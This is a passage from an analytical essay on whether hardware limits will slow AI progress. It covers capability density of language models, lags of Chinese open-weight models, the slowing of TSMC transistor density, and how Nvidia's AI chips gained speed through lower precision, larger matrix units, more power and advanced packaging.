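The boldest claim that size is becoming less important is the "densing law", proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

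To measure this, Xiao and colleagues first trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating size to loss on the test answers. These models were too weak to score much above chance, so the researchers used stronger models to fit a second curve relating loss to test scores. With both curves, they could convert any model's score into the size a reference model would need to match it. They did this for 29 open models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density available had doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025), from Tsinghua University, gives an updated figure of 3.5 months, based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025.

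One example is MiniCPM-1, a model with 2.4 billion parameters released in February 2024. It performed at least as well as Mistral 7B, which was four months older and almost three times as large. Xiao and colleagues helped develop MiniCPM, so they have an interest in small models looking good, but there is no doubt that small models are becoming more capable.

The exact rate is much less certain. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the benchmarks, and that some developers may have trained their models on similar questions. They also extrapolate from very small reference models to much larger ones. A good part of the gain also came from more training data, which adds to the cost of training. The first Llama models of 2023 were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while Xiao and colleagues assume one trillion throughout their reference curve. The 2022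 scaling law suggests that adding data brings diminishing returns.

The trend also can't continue for long. The largest Llama model of February 2023 had 65 billion parameters. If density had doubled every 3.5 months since then, a model with about 7 million parameters would match it by December 2026. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store about 3 megabytes, which is probably too little for a passable score on an exam in 57 subjects. Li's results suggest a more modest law, in which reasoning ability per parameter rises quickly for a while but factual knowledge per parameter hardly rises.

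Even so, owners of ordinary computers have gained a lot. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the score of the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in two years on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A doubled index score is not a doubled capability, so the article's comparison with Moore's law means little.

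Larger models are still ahead at any given time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) cites index scores collected by Mozilla. In September 2026, the best open model that fitted on a single GPU scored 40, which was 23 points below the leading model. The best that fitted on one server scored 52.6, which was 10 points below.

### Getting more from a model of fixed size

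A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so developers can add parameters, and with them knowledge, without adding much arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts, using only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. Li likewise found that the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token. This design therefore gets around a limit on arithmetic, but it needs more memory.

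Developers can also let a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A model with the same parameters does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow 10,000 times as much arithmetic as a one-token answer. Each step can build on the last, so the model can solve problems it could not solve in one pass.

In November 2026, OpenAI released loss figures for its models before the later stages of training. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to reasoning and to training after the initial text-prediction stage. The similarity in loss could be partly an artefact, because OpenAI used only a small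 sample of text and a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted the measurements.

More reasoning doesn't add facts, however. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning raised scores on obscure facts by only 2.3 points on average. The benefit was greatest on moderately difficult questions and vanished on the most obscure ones. Reasoning seems to help a model recall only what it has already stored.

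Tools can fill that gap. A model that can search the web doesn't need to store the date a museum opened, and one that can run a program doesn't need to do long division itself. Alex Mallen and colleagues, whose work Li cites, found that looking facts up succeeds on less popular subjects where a model's memory fails. But searching takes time, and a model needs enough knowledge to work out what to search for. An expert who has absorbed a whole field may notice a connection that someone with a good library wouldn't think to check.

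Teams of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) can try many approaches to a problem at once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and formal mathematics. Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so their attempts aren't fully independent. If the model can't take a necessary step, p is zero and more copies won't help.

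Developers are still interested in larger models. Li's estimates suggest that GPT-5.5 was substantially larger than the GPT-5 models before it. OpenAI's loss figures have also improved again since GPT-5.3, with a big drop by GPT-6.2, although better data and methods can also lower the loss.

### Chinese open-weight models as a natural experiment

Chinese developers offer a rough test of what happens when hardware limits model size. US export controls restrict their access to the best AI chips, and especially to large scale-up systems, which link chips so fast that they work almost as one machine. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, so anyone can count the parameters.

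These models are large. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) gives 744 billion total parameters for GLM-5.2, of which 40 billion are active, and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, had one trillion, so Moonshot evidently thought the extra size was worth paying for.

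In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which users can reach only through their developers' services. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed to compare models over time.

| Model | Developer's country | Total parameters | Lag at release |
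|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 405 billion | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 671 billion | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2.8 trillion | 95 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 1.1 trillion | 175 days |

The leading open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released it and 93 days behind by that date. Over more than two years, the gap at release for these flagship models stayed between about two and six months, even as the frontier advanced considerably. That would be surprising if restricted hardware had imposed a firm limit. But the Chinese models also grew about fourfold between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when size stays fixed.

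Other measures give longer lags. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable. The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) gives Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and warns that the lag could reach nine months.

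Developers of closed models keep their parameter counts secret, so we don't know how much larger these models are. Li estimates from the models' factual knowledge that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters (range 1.5 to 15 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion (range 1.1 to 11 trillion). Either model could therefore be smaller than Kimi K3 or several times larger. If the real difference is small, a short lag is weak evidence about how much a size cap would limit capability.

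Chinese developers also have less training compute. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* (2026), the author recalls shocking Kimi's researchers by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand top-end chips to use. The article adds that Chinese companies can put more of their compute into training because they adopted AI later and have fewer users to serve. A shortage of training compute would hold back a model of any size, so size probably doesn't cause all of the lag that seems to come from it. Amazon's Ergo supports this reading, since it was further behind at release than Kimi K3 even though Amazon faces no export controls.

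Learning from other models' outputs, known as distillation, biases the comparison in the opposite direction. American companies accuse Chinese companies of training on their models' answers, though several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Li looked for signs of it by checking whether two models gave the same wrong answers to obscure questions, which independently trained models hardly ever do. GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave the same answer to about a third of the 22 questions they both got wrong. That is suspicious, but 22 questions are too few to prove distillation, and both models could have learned the same errors from a common source.

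If distillation explains much of Chinese developers' success, their small lag is a poor guide to what would happen if hardware limited every developer, because a smaller model can learn from a larger one only if someone has trained the larger one.

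## How fast is transistor density still rising?

The third premise of the hardware argument is that hardware is ceasing to improve, and its defenders usually cite transistor density. Density is still rising, but much more slowly than before. The best record comes from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and Google. By its own figures, the density of its logic circuits was doubling about every two years as recently as 2018. At the pace it plans for 2025 to 2028, a doubling would take about ten years.

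### What a density figure measures

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node, and they used to name nodes after the length of a transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off. The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that features typically got 30% smaller with each generation. Cutting both length and width by 30% roughly halves a transistor's area, so about twice as many fitted in the same space. The names stopped matching gate lengths in the 1990s. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* notes that "7-nanometre" transistors have gates 15 nanometres long.

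TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, followed by A16 and A14, where the A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. TSMC puts the gain in transistor density from N2 to A14 at 20 to 25%. If the names were real lengths, going from 2 to 1.4 nanometres would double the density.

Engineers who want a fair comparison often use a formula that Mark Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, proposed while at Intel:

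density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

A NAND gate is one of the simplest logic circuits, with four transistors, and a scan flip-flop is a larger circuit that holds one bit. The weights reflect the mix of small and large circuits in a typical design. Bohr left out SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, because the amount varies so much between chips. He wanted chipmakers to report it separately.

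*The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, a post on the chip-industry blog Angstronomics, applied the formula to microscope images of an Apple chip made on N5. The chip's circuits sit in rows 210 nanometres high, with gates 51 nanometres apart. A NAND gate has four transistors and is three gate spacings wide, so it occupies 153 by 210 nanometres, which gives a density of 124 million transistors per square millimetre. A flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 spacings wide, which gives 157 million. The weighted result is 138 million, about 1.5 times the density of the previous node, N7.

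TSMC had claimed a density increase of about 1.8 times, based on a whole processor core laid out on each node. Designers can trade area for speed, so the ratio depends on which two layouts one compares. Apple's first N5 chip averaged 134 million transistors per square millimetre, which supports the lower figure. TSMC's claims are therefore better read as the most a customer might get. AI chips are often less dense, because fast circuits take up more room. Angstronomics puts Nvidia's H100, from the same generation, at a little over 90 million transistors per square millimetre.

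### Why memory and wiring shrink less than logic

Wires have become harder to shrink than transistors. Angstronomics explains that resistance and capacitance become a problem if the lowest layers of wiring are too thin and too close together. The transistors' gates are also hardly getting closer together. Most of the recent gain in logic density has come from making each row of circuits shorter, for instance by using fewer fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry current) in each transistor. In its A16 process, TSMC will also move the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires at the front.

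SRAM can't benefit much from these rearrangements because engineers already pack the six transistors in each bit about as tightly as they can. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that an SRAM cell on N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, took up 0.021 square micrometres, the same as on N5. TSMC's *Memory* gives the same cell size for N2. A table reproduced in 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists 0.0175 square micrometres for N2, but TSMC's own figure is more trustworthy.

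TSMC still made N2's memory about 10% denser by shrinking the circuits around the cells. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, explains that N2's transistors have a higher ratio of "on" current to "off" current, so one wire can serve 512 cells instead of 256, which reduces the supporting circuitry the memory needs. Chipmakers can't repeat this indefinitely.

SRAM has shrunk less than other circuitry from node to node, so the same design would devote more of a chip's area to it on newer nodes. WikiChip Fuse gives the example of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM would fill 18% of the chip on N16 (a node from the mid-2010s), 22.5% on N5, and nearly 30% on N3.

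TSMC publishes both a logic density, which covers only logic circuits, and a "chip density". Chip density assumes a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. If logic fills half of a chip's area and becomes 1.6 times denser while everything else stays the same, the whole chip becomes only 1.23 times denser, and shrinking the logic further could at most double the chip's original density.

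### Why smaller transistors stopped getting much faster

For about 30 years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why in 1974. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and reduce its voltage by 30% too:

- Twice as many transistors fit in the same area.
- Each one switches about 1.4 times as fast.
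- The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage². Both quantities fall by 30%, so the energy falls to 0.7³, or about a third.
- Each transistor's power is its energy per switch times its speed, which comes to about half.

A chip with twice as many transistors, each using half the power, gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before. This is called Dennard scaling, and it made each new node better in every respect.

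Dennard scaling failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and to run fast on a lower supply voltage it needs a lower threshold. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, imply that leakage rises a hundredfold if the threshold drops by 160 millivolts, on chips with a supply of about one volt. How steeply leakage rises depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor, so better manufacturing does not remove the problem. Voltages hardly fell from the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onward.

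At a fixed voltage, the same 30% shrink reduces the energy per switch to only 0.7 times its old value. With twice as many transistors, the chip gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre at the same speed, and twice as much if the speed also rises 1.4-fold. Chips could not handle this extra heat. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that heat per area had already risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, largely because designers had raised clock speeds faster than the transistors improved. Intel cancelled two planned processors in 2004, and clock speeds have since stayed at about 4 to 6 gigahertz.

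Designers responded to the end of Dennard scaling by putting several processors on one chip. Horowitz and colleagues point out that two circuits running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed with less energy, if the work can be split evenly between them. The arithmetic in a neural network is very easy to split this way, so the end of Dennard scaling hurt AI less than it hurt most software.

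TSMC's customers still have to choose between speed and heat. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*, a report on a TSMC workshop in November 2026, compares A14 with N2P, a refined version of N2 with the same design rules. The same circuit on A14 runs 14% faster at the same power, or uses 23% less power at the same speed. If density also rises by 25%, a chip run at the higher speed produces 25% more heat per square millimetre, while one kept at the old speed produces about 4% less. Dennard scaling would have given 40% more speed and double the density with no extra heat per square millimetre.

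Energy efficiency is now improving faster than density. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC expects the energy efficiency of its high-performance logic to rise 2.3 times between N3P (2024) and A12 (due in 2029). For a data centre with a fixed power supply, this gain may matter more than higher density.

### The record from N5 to A13

Most of the figures below come from TSMC's own announcements and web pages, and Hardwareluxx supplies the SRAM gains.

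| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Logic density | Chip density | SRAM density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | N7 | +80% (measured: +52%) | not given | not given |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | +60% | +30% | +6% |
| N2 | 2025 | N3E | +20% | +15% | +11% |
| A16 | planned for 2026 | N2P | not given | +7 to 10% | not given |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | N2 or N2P | +20 to 23% | +20% | +28% |
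| A13 | planned for 2029 | A14 | not given | +6% | not given |

The gains for A16 and A14 can't be added together, because TSMC measures both against the N2 family. TSMC (2025) promised more than 20% higher logic density for A14 than for N2. The workshop slides that Hardwareluxx saw list gains of 22% for transistor density in the layout, 23% for logic density on silicon, and 25% for a "density" that the slide apparently did not define. A13 is a small optical shrink of A14. TSMC (2026) describes another refinement, N2U, which will increase the logic density of N2P by only 2 to 3%.

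We can compare these steps by their doubling times. If density grows by a factor g over t years, it doubles every t × ln 2 ÷ ln g years. N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 and A14 is due in 2028, so they are about two and a half to three years apart. Density doubles every 7.8 years if it rises 25% in two and a half years, and every 11.4 years if it rises 20% in three. Under Moore's law, it would double every two years, which is a factor of 2.8 in three years.

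The answer changes a lot with the choice of nodes and of metric. These are the doubling times in years, counting from one calendar year of volume production to the next:

| Step | Period | Logic | Chip | SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015–2018 | 1.9 | – | – |
| N7 to N5 | 2018–2020 | 2.4 (measured: 3.3) | – | – |
| N5 to N3E | 2020–2023 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 36 |
| N3E to N2 | 2023–2025 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 13 |
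| N2 to A14 | 2025–2028 | 10 to 11 | 11 | 8.4 |
| N5 to A14 | 2020–2028 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 14 |

The first row relies on TSMC's stated threefold gain in logic density from N16 to N7. One could make Moore's law look healthy by quoting logic density up to N5, or dead by quoting SRAM density from N5 to N3E. The last row is the fairest single summary because it spans eight years, so the peculiarities of individual nodes affect it less. N3E, for example, looks poor partly because TSMC gave up some of the original N3's density to make the process cheaper.

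The logic column shows the clearest trend, with density rising more slowly at each step. SRAM density growth would instead pick up with A14, whose 28% gain would be the largest in years. But A14 is not yet in production, and even with that gain, SRAM would be only 1.5 times as dense in 2028 as in 2020.

### Roadmaps that keep slipping

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a joint forecast by engineers from across the industry. Its chairman, Paolo Gargini, told Samuel Moore in 2020 that in about 2029 chipmakers would reach the limit of what they could print, and that they could then increase density only by stacking layers of transistors. The 2020 edition forecast a gate spacing of 48 nanometres for 5-nanometre chips, but Angstronomics measured 51 nanometres on TSMC's N5.

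Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops new processes with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, more recently forecast that gate spacing will reach 42 nanometres in 2030 or 2031 and then stay there for years (Tom's Hardware, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). Those dates are close to Gargini's date for the end of ordinary shrinking.

The replacement, stacked transistors, is running late. Imec originally expected them in 2028, on the A10 node (Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*). It now expects A10 two or three years later, and stacked transistors in about 2033, on the next node. Imec had also expected the 2-nanometre generation in 2024, about a year before TSMC began volume production (Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*). If stacked transistors are delayed by another five years, density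 could almost stop rising in the 2030s.

Imec's dimensions also give a doubling time. Multiplying the gate spacing by the height of a row gives the basic unit of area for logic circuits:

- N2, in 2025: 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometres
- A14, in 2028: 45 × 115 = 5,175
- A10, in 2030 or 2031: 42 × 98 = 4,116
- A7, in 2033: 42 × 80 = 3,360
- A3, in 2038: 39 × 50 = 1,950

Density would therefore rise 3.2-fold in 13 years, doubling every 7.6 years. Moore's law would give a 90-fold increase over the same period. The plan is probably optimistic, because the organisation has missed its own dates before.

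### Does shrinking still pay?

Moore's law was also about cost. Chipmakers make chips on silicon discs called wafers, so the cost per transistor falls only if density rises faster than the cost of a wafer. For a typical chip moving from N5 to N3E, a wafer could cost up to 30% more without raising the cost per transistor. For a chip that was all SRAM, the limit was 6%.

Patel and Ahmad (2022), in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, argued that N3 had crossed this line and that "shrinking finally costs more". Other sources give this some support. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, reports that manufacturing costs rose because TSMC had to print some layers of N3 in several passes. On N3E it went back to single passes for some of those layers, which reduced the gain in density. LaPedus also writes that each new process offers less benefit for its price.

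But this evidence doesn't settle whether a transistor costs more on the newest nodes. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so outsiders can only estimate them. Even an accurate price wouldn't show TSMC's costs, because a company with few competitors and eager customers can raise its margin. Costs also usually fall as a process matures and fewer chips come out faulty, so an estimate from 2022 is a poor guide to N3E's cost today. I have moderate confidence in the weaker claim that the cost per transistor is falling much more slowly than it used to, and little confidence in any exact figure.

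TSMC's choice of machines also suggests that cost matters. Chipmakers print their smallest features with extreme-ultraviolet light, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML's newest "High-NA" machines collect light from a wider angle, which lets them print finer lines in a single pass. They cost $400 million each, about twice the price of the older ones. TSMC will not use the High-NA machines even for A13 in 2029, and will instead get more out of the machines it already has, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Intel plans to use High-NA machines for its competing node, 14A.

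### Stalled, or slowing by choice?

On the pessimistic reading, transistor density is barely rising. Growth in logic density is becoming very slow, as it already has for SRAM. The spacing between gates has almost stopped shrinking, and between nodes TSMC is releasing refinements that bring gains of a few per cent.

The other explanation is that chipmakers could shrink transistors faster but have cheaper ways to improve their products. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Reuters that Moore's law is moving from the single chip to the package, in which manufacturers join several chips. TSMC's plan to produce even A13 on its existing machines and its decision to make N3E less dense than N3 both fit this explanation.

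Choice can explain only part of the slowdown, though. Imec assumes that chipmakers will use High-NA machines from A14 onwards, yet its dimensions for that node imply a density gain of only 22%, about the same as TSMC expects without them. So more expensive machines don't seem able to restore the old pace. Intel's 14A will be a good test. If it turns out much denser than TSMC's A14, TSMC's slow progress was largely a choice.

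Transistor density has not yet stalled. In 2020, when TSMC's N5 was the newest node, Dettmers predicted that chipmakers would reach their limits within a couple of years. By TSMC's figures, N2 has 1.9 times the logic density of N5, and A14 should have about 2.3 times by 2028. Moore's law would have given a factor of 16 over those eight years. Dettmers was right that the old pace was ending, but density has kept rising well after he expected it to stop.

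## Why has the speed of AI chips grown faster than their transistor density?

Between 2020 and 2026, the number of transistors on each piece of silicon in Nvidia's leading AI chips roughly tripled, but its peak speed rose 56-fold. Smaller transistors explain only a small part of that gain. The rest came from calculating with fewer bits per number, specialised circuits and more electricity, and engineers can't repeat all of these.

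### One die from 2020 and one from 2026

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The A100 has one large die, while Rubin has two that work as one processor, so the fair comparison is between an A100 and half a Rubin. The A100's figures come from Nvidia (2020) and Nvidia's A100 datasheet. Rubin's figures are half of those in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet and its description of the Rubin architecture, which gives 336 billion transistors for the two dies together. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

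| | A100 (2020) | One Rubin die (2026) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 54 billion | 168 billion | 3.1 |
| Area | 826 mm² | about 800 mm² | 1.0 |
| Power | 400 W | 900 to 1,150 W | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 16.5 | 0.8 |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 312 | 2,000 | 6.4 |
| 8-bit integers | 624 | 125 | 0.2 |
| 4-bit (integers on A100, FP4 on Rubin) | 1,248 | 17,500 | 14 |

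For the fastest training on the A100, Nvidia recommended BF16 or a similar format, which uses 16 bits for each number. Rubin is fastest in FP4, which uses four. The 56-fold gain is the increase from 312 trillion operations per second in BF16 to 17,500 trillion in FP4, a doubling about every 13 months. A developer who still uses BF16 gets 6.4 times the speed, a doubling every 2.3 years, which is close to the old pace of Moore's law.

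Marketing makes the gain look larger than it is. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that the whole Rubin chip performs 50,000 trillion operations per second, five times the 10,000 trillion of the previous generation, Blackwell. But the Rubin figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Without sparsity, Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second, or 3.5 times Blackwell's figure.

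### Splitting the factor of 56

A chip's peak speed is the number of cores it has, times the operations each core does per tick of the clock, times the ticks per second:

- A100: 108 × 2,048 × 1.41 billion = 312 trillion
- One Rubin die: 112 × 65,536 × 2.38 billion = 17,500 trillion

Rubin's clock speed and operations per tick come from valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, an unofficial Korean analysis. Their product matches Nvidia's official total, so they are probably right.

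The number of cores has hardly changed. The clock is 1.7 times as fast, and each core does 32 times as much per tick. Numbers a quarter as long account for a factor of four. The other factor of eight comes from bigger matrix units, the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers, and those took about three times as many transistors per core. That gives the following split:

| Source of gain | Factor |
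|---|---|
| More transistors on the die | 3.1 |
| Fewer bits per number | 4 |
| More arithmetic per transistor per tick | 2.7 |
| Faster clock | 1.7 |
| All together | 56 |

Higher power lets the clock run faster and more of the transistors switch at once. The other rows already cover these effects, so power doesn't have its own.

The split also understates the effect of precision. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, because it has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives an area of 3,495 square micrometres for a 32-bit integer multiplier and 282 for an 8-bit one on an old process, so a quarter of the bits takes about a twelfth of the area. Rubin does FP4 operations almost nine times as fast as BF16 ones. If lower precision accounts for that whole speedup,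 each transistor does only about 1.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per clock tick as it did in 2020.

### Matrix units

Before a processor does arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so older GPUs spent 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. Nvidia's matrix units, called Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which cut the overhead to 16–22% of the energy used for arithmetic. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total energy.

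By Dally's count, Nvidia's chips became 1,000 times faster at running models between 2012 and 2023. He attributes a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to these complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. As with the A100 and Rubin, the gain could be divided differently, since bigger matrix units also need more transistors. But manufacturing is a minor factor on either account.

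Designers have also made AI chips faster by cutting back on circuits for work that matters less to AI. One Rubin die is slower than an A100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, and five times slower at 8-bit integer arithmetic. This approach can add no more speed once those circuits are gone.

Enlarging the matrix units creates two problems. First, when developers split a model across many GPUs, each GPU multiplies smaller blocks, which would leave part of an oversized unit idle. Nvidia therefore widened Rubin's units only along the dimension that stays large after splitting. Second, other steps become the bottleneck. Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, needs exponentials as well as multiplications, so Nvidia also had to make Rubin compute 16-bit exponentials four times as fast per core per clock cycle as Blackwell does.

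Sparsity has limits too. The version that Nvidia introduced with the A100 requires two of every four numbers to be zero, and doubles the peak speed. Nvidia found that it could prune trained models this way and retrain them with almost no loss of accuracy. Sparsity is harder to use during training, because developers don't yet know which parameters will be unimportant. It also multiplies Rubin's peak FP4 speed by only 1.4.

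### How few bits can a number have?

Four bits have only 16 possible patterns, which FP4 uses for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. These values are far too coarse for a whole model, so Nvidia's version gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale factor. A block of tiny numbers and a block of large ones can then both use the full range. Including the scale factors, each number takes about 4.5 bits.

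Experiments on running models at 4 bits are encouraging. For *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022), Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with up to 176 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model with 4-bit parameters nearly always beat a smaller one with 8-bit or 16-bit parameters, but results got worse at 3 bits. The numbers passing between layers stayed at 16 bits, so the experiments are better evidence about memory than about FP4 arithmetic.

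A model may still lose some of its knowledge at lower precision. Allen-Zhu and Li found that cutting a finished model to 4 bits sharply reduced the number of facts it could store. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that the damage from cutting precision after training grows with the amount of training data. Developers can reduce the damage by running the last part of training at low precision, so that the model adapts. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model released with most of its parameters at 4 bits.

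Training from the start at 4 bits is harder, because each adjustment to a parameter is tiny and rounding can erase it. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in FP4. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits, though it was slightly worse at programming. They kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision and rounded numbers up or down at random, so that the errors cancelled out on average. Nvidia has an interest in the result because it sells the chips, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, but training on 10 trillion tokens is a serious test. Developers who prefer to train in 8 bits get 28 times the A100's speed from one Rubin die, instead of the 56 times they would get in 4 bits.

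Going much below 4 bits would bring little benefit. Microsoft researchers trained models whose parameters could only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.6 bits each, and reported that they matched ordinary models at 3 billion parameters. But the numbers those parameters multiplied still had 8 bits. Shorter parameters also hold less information. Morris and colleagues found that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 2-bit parameters would need almost twice as many of them to memorise as much. Better formats can still make 4-bit numbers safer to use by reducing rounding errors, though they don't make the numbers shorter. Dally calculates a worst-case error of 33% for 4-bit integers and 9% for a logarithmic format.

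### How much more power can a chip use?

Nvidia's datasheet assumes that a two-die Rubin uses 1,800 watts in one configuration. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, in Tom's Hardware, gives an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts, which Nvidia reportedly chose to stay ahead of its rival AMD. Each die, with its share of the memory, therefore uses 2.3 to 2.9 times as much power as an A100 in the same area. Another such increase would bring each die to between 2,000 and 3,300 watts. Liquid cooling may allow that, but a data centre with a fixed power supply would then have to run fewer chips.

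The efficiency gain depends heavily on numerical precision. One Rubin die does 20 to 25 times as many FP4 operations per joule as an A100 does in BF16. If both use BF16, the gain is only 2.2 to 2.8 times over six years.

A chip's speed is its energy efficiency multiplied by its power. TSMC expects the efficiency of its high-performance logic to increase by a factor of 2.3 by 2029. If a die's efficiency rose that much and its power doubled, a die made around 2030 would be 4.6 times as fast as Rubin's at the same precision. Better circuit design could add to that, but another 56-fold gain in six years looks very unlikely.

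### Joining several dies into one processor

Chipmakers can't make the die bigger because their printing machines can expose only about 800 square millimetres at a time, and the A100 already filled that area. *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, by Liu and Wong, TSMC's chairman and chief scientist at the time, describes the alternative, called advanced packaging. TSMC makes the dies and memory stacks separately, then places them side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains only wiring. Its wires are much finer and shorter than those on a circuit board, so the dies can exchange data fast enough to work as one processor.

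In 2024, Liu and Wong forecast a processor with a trillion transistors within a decade. TSMC plans to be able to join 10 large dies and 20 memory stacks by 2028, The Standard reports. Rubin has two dies and eight stacks. Ten dies like Rubin's would have 1.7 trillion transistors, do 175,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, and need 9 to 11.5 kilowatts of power.

Packaging therefore improves speed per processor much more than speed per unit of silicon area. A package of ten dies still needs ten times as much wafer area as a single die, and nearly ten times as much electricity. The main benefit is that ten dies in one package can work together more closely than ten in separate packages, because moving data over shorter distances takes less time and energy.

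Large packages are also hard to make. Silicon and the materials around it expand by different amounts as they heat up, so the package can bend or crack. The analyst Ian Cutress told Reuters that this had already caused trouble with Rubin, and that TSMC had not directly explained how it would solve the problem.

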